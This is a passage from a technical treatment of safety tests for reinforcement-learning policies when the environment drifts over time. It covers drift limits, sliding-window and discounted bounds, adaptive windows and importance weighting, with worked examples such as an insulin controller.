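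$$\rho_i(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_i(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,R_i(s,a),$$

where $d_i(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$, and $R_i(s,a)$ is the mean reward there for action $a$.

Two things can change from one episode to the next. If every mean reward changes by at most $\varepsilon_R$, their weighted average does too, and the factor in front turns this into at most $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. A change in the dynamics works through the shares $d_i(s)$. If the transition probabilities change by $\varepsilon_P$, the shares change by at most $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$ in total, because a step that leads to a different state also affects all the steps after it. Multiplying by the largest reward and by the factor in front, and adding the two parts, gives the most that the return can change per episode:

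$$L=\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R .$$

Over $h$ episodes the return can change by at most $Lh$. This is called a Lipschitz bound, with $L$ as the Lipschitz constant.

Take $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$, $\varepsilon_P=0.001$ and $\varepsilon_R=0$. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, and $L=9.9$. An $\varepsilon_P$ of 0.001 is tiny. It counts both the probability that one next state loses and the probability that another gains, so it corresponds to one transition in 2,000 going somewhere else. Rescaled to costs between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

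$$v=\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P}{2(1-\gamma)}+\frac{\varepsilon_R}{2R_{\max}},$$

which is 0.0495 per episode here. A candidate at 0.10 could exceed a limit of 0.20 in the third episode, and after 21 episodes the bound allows any cost at all. (Rescaling removes one factor of $1-\gamma$, which only reflected the wider range of returns. The other is a real amplification, and it affects changes in dynamics but not changes in rewards.)

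The bound can be nearly tight when $\gamma=0.99$. Chandak and colleagues show that it can hold with equality, but their example uses $\gamma=0$, where the term for the dynamics vanishes. With $\gamma=0.99$, a machine that earns 1 per step while it works and −1 per step forever after it breaks has an expected return of 100 if it never breaks, and about 90.6 if it breaks with probability 0.0005 per step. This drop of 9.4 is close to the 9.9 that the bound allows.

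Few systems are this fragile, but an operator who assumes only a limit on the dynamics has to plan for those that are. Chandak and colleagues therefore make an assumption about performance instead. They argue that the effect of a treatment, the usefulness of recommendations or the quality of a robot's controller usually doesn't change sharply between consecutive episodes. Their assumption is stronger than a limit $v$, which allows a curve of any shape. They require each policy's performance to follow a curve from a fixed family, plus independent noise, so that their algorithm, SPIN, can extrapolate it.

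A limit on how fast $J_t(\pi)$ may change is harder to check than a limit on the dynamics. An engineer can measure friction, but $J_t(\pi)$ depends on the policy, so the limit must hold for every policy that the search might propose. The Lipschitz bound holds for every policy, but only if the distribution of starting states stays fixed, so it doesn't cover cases such as a clinic that begins to see teenagers.

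### Choosing a value for $v$

Past records are the obvious starting point for setting the limit. Feng measured how the error of locked prediction models, which are never updated, changed over about a decade in two data sets. One model predicted deaths in hospital from the records of intensive-care patients in Boston, and its average error rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. The other predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews from their text. It was trained only on data from January 2008, and its average error rose from 0.85 stars at first to 1.15 stars in 2018. Dividing this 0.30-star increase by the four-star range gives a rise of 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.0006 a month.

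These are average rates, but $v$ is supposed to be a maximum. The hospital figure probably also understates the drift, because the data's curators shifted dates at random within a one-year window to protect privacy, which blurs changes over time. Averages can also hide seasonal changes. If a policy's cost follows a yearly sine wave between 0.10 and 0.20, comparing one January with the next shows no drift. The average rate between the low and the high is 0.00055 a day, while the fastest rate is $\pi\times0.10/365$, or 0.00086 a day (here $\pi$ is the number).

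Records of a system that keeps updating can also hide drift, because the updates may have offset it and kept the cost level. To measure drift separately from the updates, the operator can freeze one policy and re-test it at intervals on a small, randomly chosen share of episodes. Suppose two blocks of $m$ re-tests each give independent costs between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true increase between the blocks exceeds the observed one by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/m}$ with probability at most $\alpha$. With one re-test a day, two consecutive blocks of 145 days are enough to estimate the daily rate to within 0.001 at $\alpha=0.05$. If the midpoints of the blocks are a year apart, the margin falls to 0.0004, because drift accumulates while sampling noise doesn't. However, the longer gap leaves more of the changes between the blocks unmeasured.

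Re-testing one frozen policy may not be enough to measure how fast the environment is changing. A cautious dosing rule can perform steadily while a patient's insulin sensitivity changes, but a candidate that gives larger doses may not. It makes sense to re-test several policies that behave differently, including one close to the candidates the search tends to propose.

Domain knowledge can fill some of the gaps. If physiology limits how far insulin sensitivity can vary, the operator can simulate the candidate at both extremes and cap the total change, however long the certificate lasts. A planned sensor upgrade will probably cause a jump, so the certificate should end on that date. Otherwise, the operator would have to use a very large $v$ for every other day too.

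None of this shows that $v$ will hold in the future. The argument about two environments applies to rates of change as well as to costs. Two environments can have drifted at the same rate so far, and the rate can triple in one of them tomorrow. An operator could assume a limit on how fast the rate itself changes, but that is also an assumption about the future. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) describes an industrial motor whose wear has no effect on performance until the motor breaks and performance collapses. Every re-test before the breakdown would have given an estimate of $v$ near zero. Doubling the largest rate on record is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't come with a confidence level.

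The test should also account for drift when $v$ is small. Chandak and colleagues (2020) tried a safety test that ignored drift on a simulated shop at three speeds of change. It violated the safety requirement 19.8% of the time at the lowest speed, 15.3% at the middle one and 11.9% at the highest. They attribute this to fast drift making the estimates noisier, which lowers the test's confidence and makes it keep the old policy more often, while slow drift leaves the estimates looking reliable.

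### Reporting how much drift a certificate can withstand

Since nobody can prove a value of $v$, a reader of the certificate should be able to see how much depends on it. Suppose the test uses the $n$ most recent episodes, whose average age is $(n-1)/2$, and the reweighted costs lie between 0 and 1. The candidate passes if

$$\hat J(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_k)}{2n}}+v\Big(h+\frac{n-1}{2}\Big)\le c .$$

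The last term on the left allows for drift since the data were collected and for drift still to come. Solving for $v$ gives the largest drift rate at which the certificate still holds:

$$v^*=\frac{c-\hat J(\pi)-\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta_k)/(2n)}}{h+(n-1)/2} .$$

For $n=1{,}000$ days, an observed average of 0.10, $\delta_k=0.05$, $c=0.20$ and $h=50$, the limit is about 0.00011 per day, which the reader can compare with the drift in the records. A drift rate of 0.00002 per day, roughly that of the Yelp model, is well below the limit, but the seasonal swing described above drifts at about eight times the limit.

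The length of the certificate is very sensitive to $v$. With the same data, the candidate is certified for 726 days if $v=0.00005$ and for 113 days if $v=0.0001$. At $v=0.000125$ it can't be certified even for today, because the data are already too old. (How many episodes to use for a given $v$ is a question for the design of the test.)

Reporting $v^*$ uses none of the error budget. Random variation in the data affects only the first two terms, and $v$ enters afterwards, so the same 95% confidence covers every value of $v$ at once. Readers who distrust the operator's choice of $v$ can substitute their own. The operator must fix the value that decides the deployment before the test, using evidence about the environment, rather than look at $v^*$ first and then assume a $v$ just below it.

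### When the policy causes the drift

So far the environment has drifted at the same rate regardless of the policy. Chandak and colleagues (2023) give an example in which the policy affects the drift. A robot can do its daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the next day's reward for both walking and running. On any given day running is better, so a method that treats the wear as an outside influence chooses to run every day and makes the damage worse.

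This makes past records a poor guide to $v$. Suppose each run raises the robot's expected cost by 0.001, and the logged policy ran on one day in ten. The records will show a drift of 0.0001 a day. A candidate that runs on nine days in ten will cause a drift of 0.0009 a day, and no re-test before deployment would reveal this. In one simulation by Chandak and colleagues, a policy that mostly walked was in use for 2,000 episodes, during which the performance of a policy that often ran declined slowly. That performance declined faster as soon as the running policy was deployed.

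Limits on how the environment may change differ in whether they let past actions influence that change. The 2020 method assumes no such influence. Under Feng's condition, the next period may depend on everything that has happened so far, including which models were deployed, as long as the discrepancy stays within $V$. Her examples are clinicians who come to trust or distrust a model, and feedback loops that make an initially fair model unfair. In one of her simulations, whenever a repeated t-test approves a new model, the patient population changes so that the model does worse than declining to predict. The t-test performed poorly in this simulation, although it had performed well when the population was stable.

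The limit $v$ can cover such reactions in the same way, but it must then hold for every sequence of policies that the system might run. Successive costs also stop being independent, because each episode affects the next, but the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives the same half-width without independence, provided that each cost stays between 0 and 1. Choosing $v$ is harder than handling this dependence, because $v$ must cover the reaction to a policy that has never run.

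Instead of limiting the size of changes, the 2023 paper makes an assumption about their structure. Performance may change, even in jumps, but the way it responds to the running policy must stay fixed, and a policy's recent performance must contain enough information to predict its next one. The motor that wears out unseen violates this assumption. When the assumption holds, the paper's algorithm, OPEN, can use old logs to estimate how a candidate's performance would change if the candidate were running. It applies importance sampling to two consecutive episodes, correcting for the logged policy's effect on the environment in the first and for the actions that policy took in the second. It then multiplies the two weights, so the estimates can be very noisy. For example, if each episode has a weight of 8, the pair has a weight of 64.

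Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the robot and three other simulated tasks, with 30 trials for each setting. In the tasks where the policy caused some of the drift, OPEN generally predicted future performance better than a method designed only for outside drift, though its errors were sometimes still large when drift was fast. OPEN produces a single estimate without a confidence interval, and Chandak and colleagues say that using it as it stands in safety-critical settings would be "irresponsible". An operator can use it to detect that a candidate is likely to speed up the drift, and so that $v$ is too low, but not to get the upper bound that a safety test needs.

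If the policy that produced the log stays in place, no correction is needed, because the past drift already includes that policy's effects. The difficulty arises with each update, and it grows as the candidate's behaviour differs more from the old policy's. If the system controls many separate robots or treats many patients, the operator can first run the candidate on a few of them and measure the drift it causes there. This works only if the pilot group responds like the rest, the two groups don't influence each other, and the pilot lasts long enough for wear or fatigue to show.

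## Testing a new policy on recent or discounted data

Once the operator has fixed a drift limit $v$, the safety test can use old episodes again, because $v$ caps how far a policy's expected cost can have moved since each of them. The test takes the average observed cost over a window of the $n$ most recent episodes and adds two allowances, one for chance in the data and one for drift. As the window gets longer, the allowance for chance shrinks and the allowance for drift grows, so each $v$ has a best window length. Even at that length, the total allowance can be uncomfortably large.

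### The best window

The formula for the tolerable drift rate $v^*$ already contained both allowances. Its drift term comes from the ages of the episodes: one of age $a$ can have had an expected cost at most $va$ below today's, and the average age is $(n-1)/2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

$$J_{t+h}(\pi)\le \hat J(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}+\frac{v(n-1)}{2}+vh .$$

The term $vh$ is the same for every $n$, so the best window doesn't depend on how long the certificate has to last. Replacing $n-1$ by $n$ and setting the derivative of the other two terms to zero gives

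$$n^*=\left(\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2}}{v}\right)^{2/3},\qquad \text{smallest allowance}=\frac32\left(\frac{v\ln(1/\delta)}{2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

At $n^*$, the allowance for chance is twice the allowance for drift. The table shows the result for $\delta=0.05$ and $h=0$, and the highest observed average that passes when the limit is $c=0.20$.

| Drift rate $v$ per episode | Best window $n^*$ | Smallest allowance | Highest average that passes |
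|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.37 | none |
| 0.001 | 114 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.0001 | 531 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.00001 | 2,465 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

When $v=0.001$, the allowance is 0.17 after four months of operation and still 0.17 after ten years, because the extra years lie outside the window. In a fixed environment, 1,000 days would have reduced it to 0.039. For the insulin controller, with a cost of 1 on a day with hypoglycemia and 0 otherwise, a candidate passes only if hypoglycemia occurred on at most 3 of the 114 days. A candidate whose true cost is 0.10, half the limit, passes less than 1% of the time. Above $v=0.0016$, even a candidate with no hypoglycemia on record fails. Under drift, candidates must therefore have a safety margin before anyone tests them, because more data will not provide one.

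The allowance scales with the cube root of $v$, so a tenfold reduction in $v$ cuts it by a factor of only 2.15. The same scaling applies to pooling patients, which is often an easier way to reduce the allowance. If 100 similar patients use the controller and $J_t(\pi)$ is their average cost, a drift of 0.001 a day is 0.00001 per episode. The best window is then 2,465 episodes, or about 25 days, and the allowance falls to 0.04.

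A better test can't avoid this trade-off. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, derive the same one for the current loss of a given prediction model, with a best window of order $v^{-2/3}$ and an error of order $v^{1/3}$, and cite earlier work showing that this order is optimal. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, gives the matching lower bound for estimating a distribution over $k$ possible values, which covers a cost that is either 0 or 1 as the case $k=2$. To see why, suppose the chance of a bad day was 0.10 until sixty days ago and has risen by 0.001 a day since. It is now 0.16, but the rise has produced only about two extra bad days so far, and the count over sixty days typically varies by more than that by chance.

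A sharper inequality such as Bernstein's can reduce the constant because it uses the variance of the costs, which is small when bad days are rare. If the operator knew that the variance was at most 0.09, the half-width at $n=114$ would be 0.086 instead of the 0.115 from Hoeffding's inequality. But the operator usually has to estimate the variance from the same window, and in the version of Bernstein's inequality that Han and colleagues use, the correction for estimating it is 0.087 by itself at this sample size.

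The window's length matters little near the optimum. Halving the window from $n^*$ raises the allowance by 11%, and doubling it raises the allowance by 14%. But choosing a window without regard to the optimum can make the allowance much larger. With $v=0.001$ and a window of 1,000 days, it is 0.54.

A wrong $v$ is more serious than a wrong $n$. Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, point out that an algorithm which overestimates the drift uses too little data, while one which underestimates it uses too much and incurs a large drift error. Underestimating is worse for a safety test because it can void the certificate, whereas overestimating leads the test to reject good candidates.

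### When the certificate expires

If a candidate passes with room to spare, the operator can spend the room on time. Solving the bound for $h$ gives the last episode for which it still guarantees a cost within $c$:

$$h_{\max}=\frac{1}{v}\left(c-\hat J(\pi)-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\frac{v(n-1)}{2}\right).$$

The bracketed term is the spare margin, and dividing it by the drift rate gives the number of days the certificate remains valid. For the controller with $v=0.001$ and $n=114$, a certificate based on a record with no bad days is valid for 28 days. One bad day in the window reduces that to 20 days, two to 11, and three to 2.

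A well-chosen window can make the certificate last considerably longer. With an observed average of 0.10 and $v=0.0001$, the 1,000-day window used earlier gave a certificate for 113 days. If the last 531 days have the same average, a test on those days alone gives a certificate for 203 days. However, the operator has to choose the window length before looking at the averages, because trying several lengths and keeping the most favourable one is a form of multiple testing.

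When a certificate expires, the data no longer support its statement, though the policy may still be safe. The operator can renew the certificate by testing the same policy on a newer window, but each renewal needs its own share of the error budget. A controller with 20-day certificates needs about 18 renewals a year. Expiry also applies to policies kept in reserve, so Daedalus, for example, would need a date beside every entry on its list of safe policies, including the doctor's original prescription.

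### Discounting instead of cutting off

A window gives full weight to an episode of age 113 and none to one of age 114, which looks arbitrary. The discounted test gives an episode of age $a$ a weight proportional to $\lambda^a$, with $\lambda$ slightly below 1. In a long log, the weights $w_a=(1-\lambda)\lambda^a$ add up to 1. Hoeffding's inequality for a weighted average has the sum of squared weights where the equal-weight version has $1/n$, and here

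$$\sum_{a\ge0}w_a^2=\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{1-\lambda^2}=\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted episodes that would give the same precision, is therefore $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$. The mean age of the data is $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ episodes when measured from the latest episode, or $1/(1-\lambda)$ when measured from the next episode, which is the first in which the candidate could run.

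With $\lambda=0.99$, the effective sample size is 199 and the mean age is 99, the same mean age as a window of 199 episodes. The mean ages match whenever the window length $n$ equals the effective sample size $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$, because then $(n-1)/2=\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. Under a limit on steady drift, the two tests have identical allowances, and the best $\lambda$ is $(n^*-1)/(n^*+1)$, where $n^*$ is the best window length. For $v=0.001$, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.983.

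The window and the discounted average respond differently to a jump in cost. Suppose a candidate's expected cost jumps from 0.10 to 0.30. A jump of this size breaks the drift limit, so neither bound is valid just afterwards. After 100 episodes, old data still make up 50% of the window but only 37% of the discounted average, so the discounted average is closer to the new cost in expectation. The window becomes closer after about 159 episodes. After 199 episodes, the window contains nothing from before the jump, and its bound is valid again if no other jump has occurred. The discounted average still gives the old data a weight of $0.99^{199}$, or 13.5%, and has an expected value of 0.273. The old weight takes 459 episodes to fall below 1% and never reaches zero. An operator who expects jumps should use a window, or cut the discounted weights off at some age.

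Discounting is practical for software because the system can update a discounted sum without storing old episodes. Researchers have long used it in bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown rewards. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves a Hoeffding-type inequality for discounted averages that holds even when the choice of which episodes to count depends on earlier results. The inequality covers a system that re-tests a frozen policy more often when recent results look bad.

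### Why a confidence sequence does not fit a sliding window

Everything so far concerns a single test on a date fixed in advance. An operator would rather check the window every day and certify the candidate the first time its average is low enough.

An operator can check a confidence sequence every day, but *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) makes explicit that under drift the sequence covers the average expected cost since the start. To bound the total cost over a window of the last $n$ episodes, the operator has to subtract the total up to the day the window opened from the total up to today. An upper bound on the difference needs an upper bound on the total up to today and a lower bound on the earlier total.

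Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, uses this subtraction to bound the average miss rate of prediction intervals over a rolling window. Both totals include uncertainty from the whole history. With one of the margins Fang considers and $\delta=0.05$, the total after 1,000 days is uncertain by 64 and the total after 886 days by 60. Dividing the sum of these uncertainties by the window of 114 days gives a margin of 1.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. The margin grows over time, because the uncertainty of the totals grows roughly with the square root of elapsed time while the window stays the same. Fang finds that the margin vanishes for windows that grow fast enough, but not for fixed ones. Growing windows don't help a safety test, because the drift allowance $vn/2$ grows with them.

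In a fixed environment, the operator may intersect all the intervals seen so far, since one fixed value lies in all of them. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) advises against this under drift. As the value moves, the intersection keeps bounds that applied to earlier values, and there may eventually be no value that satisfies them all.

The simplest repair is to fix the test dates in advance, give each date a share of the error budget $\delta$, and use the ordinary windowed bound on each. The operator can also start a fresh confidence sequence at the beginning of each block of, say, 114 days. The sequence then covers the average since the block began, and adding $v$ times the mean age of the data extends it to the present. Daily checks within the block increase the half-width on day 114 from 0.115 to 0.173, with the same type of one-sided margin. Each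 new block also needs its own share of $\delta$.

An e-process can use the drift limit directly. Fix a date $d$ on which the certificate is to end. If the candidate's cost exceeds $c$ on any day from now until $d$, then its expected cost on an earlier day $i$ must have been more than $c-v(d-i)$, or drift couldn't have carried it over the limit in time. So the gambler bets against this lower threshold, and the money is multiplied each day by

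$$1+\big(c-v(d-i)-\text{cost}_i\big),$$

with no bet on days whose threshold is below zero. Under the null hypothesis no bet has a positive expected profit, so Ville's inequality applies and the operator may look every day. In the earlier example, a candidate that cost exactly 0.10 every day needed 32 days to reach 20 units. With $v=0.001$ it needs 39 days if the certificate covers only the last of them, and 63 days if it has to last 20 days longer. Steady costs are the favourable case. If each cost is 0 or 1 with the same average, even the best choice of bets typically multiplies the money only about fourfold, because episodes more than 100 days old are no longer evidence against the null.

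*Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) adapts an asymptotic confidence sequence to an exponentially smoothed mean, a type of discounted average, by treating it as an ordinary average of rescaled observations. The error rate is approximate and relies on long samples. The result covers a smoothed average of past data, so a safety test would still have to add the drift allowance to it.

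### Choosing the window without knowing the drift rate

All these tests require knowing $v$ in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, show that an algorithm can choose a nearly optimal window from the data alone, which had been an open question for some years. Their result covers a whole class of functions, but a safety test needs only one, the candidate's cost.

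The rule starts with the latest episode and keeps doubling the window. At each step it compares the average over the last $r$ episodes with the average over the last $2r$. If the two differ by at most $4S(r,\delta)$, it accepts the longer window and continues. Otherwise, it stops and returns $r$. Here $S(r,\delta)$ is a bound on the sampling error that holds for all the doubled windows at once, and it shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt r$. The comparison tests whether doubling the window is likely to do more harm than good, without estimating the drift.

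The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the resulting estimate is at most a constant times

$$\min_{r}\left[\frac{C_1}{\sqrt r}+C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\ln(r+1)/\delta)}{r}}+\max_{a<r}\big|J_t(\pi)-J_{t-a}(\pi)\big|\right],$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants of the sampling error. Up to the constant and the double logarithm, this is as good as choosing the window with full knowledge of the drift. It can even beat the fixed window $n^*$. If a cost goes up by $v$ one day and down by $v$ the next, it never moves far, and old data stay useful. An operator who knows only $v$ would still discard everything older than $n^*$, while the adaptive rule can go on doubling. For binary classifiers, Mazzetto and Upfal also show that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, again up to constants.

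The rule is inadequate as a safety test, though, because its guarantee contains the unknown drift $|J_t(\pi)-J_{t-a}(\pi)|$, so the operator can't compute the bound and compare it with $c$. The operator knows that the estimate is about as good as possible, but not how accurate it is. Mazzetto explains that one episode per time step isn't enough to determine the drift, because you can't tell from a single outcome how its distribution differed from the one at the previous step.

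The constants are a second obstacle. For a single cost between 0 and 1, one can take $C_1=1/2$ and $C_2=1/\sqrt2$. At $\delta=0.05$ and $r=1{,}024$, the threshold $4S$ is then 0.512. The averages over the last $r$ and the last $2r$ episodes cannot differ by more than 0.5, so the rule cannot stop before the window reaches 2,048 episodes, however much the environment changes. For the patient whose candidate policy had an expected cost of 0.10 for 900 days and 0.30 for the last 100, the rule returns a window of 512 days. The expected average over that window is 0.14, which makes the unsafe policy look safe. The computable part of the proof's error bound is $21S$, and the first window in the doubling sequence that brings it below 0.10 has about a million episodes. The theorem is about rates, so this doesn't count against it, but an operator who wants the rule to react within months has to shrink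 the constants and give up the proof's guarantee.

Han and colleagues use a finer comparison. For each window, they compute the average and its half-width, then compare the average with that of every shorter window. Any difference beyond the two windows' half-widths counts as estimated bias, and they choose the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and half-width. The resulting error is at most three times the smallest sum of true bias and estimated half-width among the windows. But the estimated bias can be zero when the true bias isn't, so this method doesn't yield a certificate either.

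In their experiments, they used the method to choose among prediction models and compared it with fixed windows. For simplicity, they set the constant for the range of the loss to zero. The first task was to estimate the weekly share of deep-learning papers on a preprint server over 200 weeks, with slow drift. The second was to predict apartment prices in Dubai over 192 months, with more abrupt changes. The table gives the average errors, with windows in weeks for the first task and months for the second.

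| Task | Adaptive | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper topics (error × 1,000) | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Apartment prices (mean squared error) | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

The adaptive method was not the best in either task, but it was never far behind. The window of 64 was best in one task and among the worst in the other.

More recent variants address particular weaknesses. Mazzetto replaces the worst-case sampling error with one estimated from the data, which should suit costs that are nearly always zero. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) extends the comparison of windows to quantiles, which an operator would need if the limit applied to the worst 5% of days instead of the average. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) uses wavelets, which separate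 signal from noise at several time scales, to reach optimal error rates without an explicit window.

An operator can still use adaptive windows in two ways without weakening the certificate. The first is to check whether the assumed $v$ is too small. If the doubling rule stops at $r$, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the cost has differed from its current value by more than $S(r,\delta)$ at some point in the last $2r$ episodes. If changes in both directions obey the limit, $v$ must then exceed $S(r,\delta)/(2r-1)$. The second is to keep $v$ and use the data to choose among a few windows. With the eleven windows 1, 2, 4, ..., 1,024, giving each an error share of $\delta/11$ makes all eleven upper bounds hold at once, so the operator may use the lowest. At $\delta=0.05$ this widens each half-width by 34%.

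### Old data that can still be used

A window discards all data older than a cutoff, regardless of what has changed. If the operator knows what has changed, much of the discarded data may still be usable.

The best case is when only the cost rule changes and the operator can recompute old costs from the logged blood-sugar readings. The drift limit then needs to cover only changes in users and dynamics, so $v$ may be smaller and the window longer. But certificates issued under the old rule are void because they concern a different cost.

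When only the mix of users has changed, reweighting works. Suppose the log comes from a clinic with 90% adults and 10% teenagers, and the clinic now has 60% and 40%. Each adult's episode gets the weight $0.6/0.9=0.67$ and each teenager's $0.4/0.1=4$. The average squared weight is

$$0.9\times0.67^2+0.1\times4^2=2 ,$$

so 1,000 logged days are worth 500, and the half-width rises from 0.039 to 0.055. That is a modest price for keeping old data. The method assumes that adults respond as adults did before and teenagers as teenagers did, and the old log must contain some of each.

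Reweighting also assumes that the operator knows the new mix. Fang notes that existing guarantees under reweighting are exact only for known weights, and that errors in estimated weights invalidate the guarantees. With two groups, the effect of such errors is easy to bound. If the share of teenagers may be off by up to 5 percentage points, the average cost is off by at most 0.05 times the difference between the groups' average costs, and the operator can add that amount to the bound. Counting who comes to the clinic requires no outcome data, so the mix is easy to estimate well.

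Past conditions may also return. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2021) divides a log into a few hidden states, such as users shopping and users reading the news, and estimates a policy's value in each state from the episodes assigned to it. Data from last winter can then support an estimate for this winter, but every wrongly assigned episode adds to the error. The paper's change-detection method has a proven limit on wrong assignments, provided that the changes are large and far apart. Its method based on a hidden Markov model did better in practice but has no such proof.

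If costs themselves have shifted in an unknown way, old data can still serve as a prediction that new data correct. Let $m(s,a)$ be the cost that a model trained on old data predicts for action $a$ in situation $s$. For $n$ new episodes with one decision each, the estimate is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i)\,m(s_i,a)+w_i\big(X_i-m(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $w_i$ is the importance weight and $X_i$ the observed cost. The first part is what the old data predict for the candidate. The second is the average amount by which the new costs differ from the prediction. If the old model predicts 0.10 and the new costs turn out 0.05 higher on average, the estimate is 0.15. It is unbiased however bad the model is. A good model makes it more precise, because only the prediction errors remain to be averaged: if the standard deviation falls from 0.3 to 0.1, a ninth of the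 new episodes will do.

Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, replace $m$ by $\beta_1+\beta_2m$ and fit the two coefficients to the new episodes by regression, so that an outdated model gets a small $\beta_2$ and harms the estimate less. They tested this regression-assisted estimator on two recommendation tasks. In the first, built from a YouTube data set, they made the rewards follow noisy sine waves. The second used real film ratings from about 2,000 active users, in 24 periods of 60 days. The window length strongly affected the error of the ordinary sliding-window estimators but had little effect on that of the regression-assisted estimator. A model trained on just one past period was enough to make the error much smaller than that of importance sampling on new data alone.

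The intervals matter more for safety. Liu and colleagues computed nominal 95% intervals and counted how often they contained the true value. Intervals from new data alone and from the corrected predictions had the desired coverage, and the regression-assisted ones were the narrowest. The sliding-window intervals had poor coverage, even with only one past period in the film task. They lacked a drift allowance such as the term $v(n-1)/2$, which is meant to prevent these failures. In a third task with ten decisions per episode and only ten episodes per period, one-sided regression-assisted bounds were again valid and tight.

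The interval has two weaknesses as a certificate. Fitting the coefficients to the new data introduces a small bias, and the interval relies on a normal approximation, so its 95% coverage holds only for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality would avoid the approximation, but it ignores variance and so would not benefit from the better predictions. The theory also assumes that rewards stay constant within each period and that the operator knows when the periods begin. If costs drift within a period, the test still needs an allowance for the drift.

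When only the costs have changed, the operator can also average the predictions over old situations, because the first part of the estimate doesn't need outcomes. Liu and colleagues found that this did about as well as knowing the distribution of situations exactly.

### What importance sampling does to the window

The numbers for windows left out the importance weights that a new candidate needs. If the largest weight is $M$, the half-width grows by a factor of $M$ while the drift allowance for a given window stays the same. Repeating the optimisation gives

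$$n^*_M=M^{2/3}n^*,\qquad \text{smallest allowance}=M^{2/3}\times\frac32\left(\frac{v\ln(1/\delta)}{2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Collecting $M^2$ times as much data restores the precision in a fixed environment, but it doesn't help under drift because the additional data are too old. To restore the allowance, $v$ would have to be $M^2$ times smaller.

In the earlier example of three doses a day, $M=8$. With $v=0.001$, the best window grows from 114 to 458 days and the allowance from 0.17 to 0.69. Even $M=2$ gives an allowance of 0.27, which is more than the whole limit of 0.20. For any candidate to pass, $M$ must stay below about 1.26, so the candidate can make each of the three doses at most 8% likelier than the running policy does. With $v=0.0001$, $M$ can be as large as about 4.

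The loss also shows in how few days get a nonzero weight. Suppose the running policy chooses between two doses at random three times a day, and the candidate picks the same dose every time. A day then gets a weight of 8 if all three doses match and 0 otherwise. In a window of 114 days, about 14 match.

A common remedy is to clip the weights at some maximum value. Hong and colleagues explain that clipping reduces the variance but underestimates the reward. Underestimating rewards is a safe error, but clipping the weights of costly episodes underestimates the cost and makes the candidate look safer than it is. The operator should therefore clip the weights when estimating $1-\text{cost}$ and subtract the result from 1, so that any bias from clipping overstates the expected cost.

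The search can also help by proposing only candidates close to the running policy, so that the system changes in several small steps, each tested separately. A running policy's own episodes have a weight of 1, so once they fill most of the window, renewing its certificate is much easier than obtaining the first one.

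## Forecasting a policy's future cost from its past trend

A sliding window discards old episodes because their costs may no longer apply, but those episodes also show how a policy's cost has been changing. If the change follows a regular pattern, the operator can fit a curve to the whole log and extend it to the days on which the policy will run. This replaces the drift limit $v$ with the stronger assumption that the pattern will continue.

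Suppose a candidate's expected cost has risen in a straight line from 0.05 to 0.15 over 1,000 days. Its average is 0.10, but a fitted line predicts about 0.15 for tomorrow. If daily costs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the forecast's one-sided 95% margin is 0.031 under a normal approximation. Under the same approximation, with $v=0.0001$, the best window's allowance is 0.043. Four times as many days of data would halve the forecast's margin but would not change the window's allowance.

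The forecast is still a weighted sum of daily costs, but some of the weights are negative. With $n$ days of data, they fall linearly from $4/n$ for the latest day to $-2/n$ for the oldest. A day of hypoglycemia three years ago therefore lowers the forecast, because it makes the trend look more favourable. This is correct if the trend is real, but otherwise the forecast counts old harm as evidence of present safety.

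### How SPIN makes and tests a forecast

SPIN (Safe Policy Improvement for Non-stationary settings; Chandak et al., 2020) uses such forecasts in a safety test. The test is meant to ensure that, with probability at least $1-\delta_k$, the new policy does at least as well in episode $t+h$ as an existing policy known to be safe. The original paper uses rewards, but the method works the same way with costs.

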